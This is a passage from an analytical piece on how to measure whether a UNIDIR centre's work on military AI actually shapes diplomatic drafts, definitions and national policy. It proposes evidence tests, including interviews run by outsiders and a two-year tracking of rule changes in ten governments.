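Good evidence of influence would follow a piece of the Centre's work into a decision.

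| Route | Good evidence of influence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft language | A delegation proposes the Centre's wording and the final text keeps it | A UNIDIR researcher spoke at the meeting |
| Definitions | Negotiators use the lexicon to resolve a dispute over a word | Many people downloaded the lexicon |
| National policy | A ministry changes a rule after working with the Centre | Its officials attended a course |
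| Contact between official meetings | Delegates bring a compromise from the Forum into formal talks | The Forum has many participants |

Even the better evidence is not conclusive, because several institutes may recommend the same wording, and a ministry may have planned its reform before it consulted UNIDIR. UNIDIR could check by comparing drafts from before and after its advice, and by asking the officials involved what they would otherwise have done. Someone outside the institute should conduct the interviews, because officials tend to give polite answers to people who have helped them for free.

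Diplomats often borrow language without naming its author, so a lack of public credit alone would be weak evidence that the Centre had failed. The evidence would be stronger if, by the end of 2028, no delegation had used the Centre's definitions or drafts, no ministry could point to a rule it had changed with the Centre's help, and the same experts were still meeting each other at every conference. It would then be fair to conclude that the Centre had sustained discussion without affecting decisions.

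If states failed to agree on a treaty in 2028, that would be much weaker evidence against the Centre, because a single state could block agreement. Changes in national policy would be a fairer test. UNIDIR could choose ten governments that ask for help with the guidelines it published in October 2026, record their existing rules on military AI, and publish what has changed two years later.
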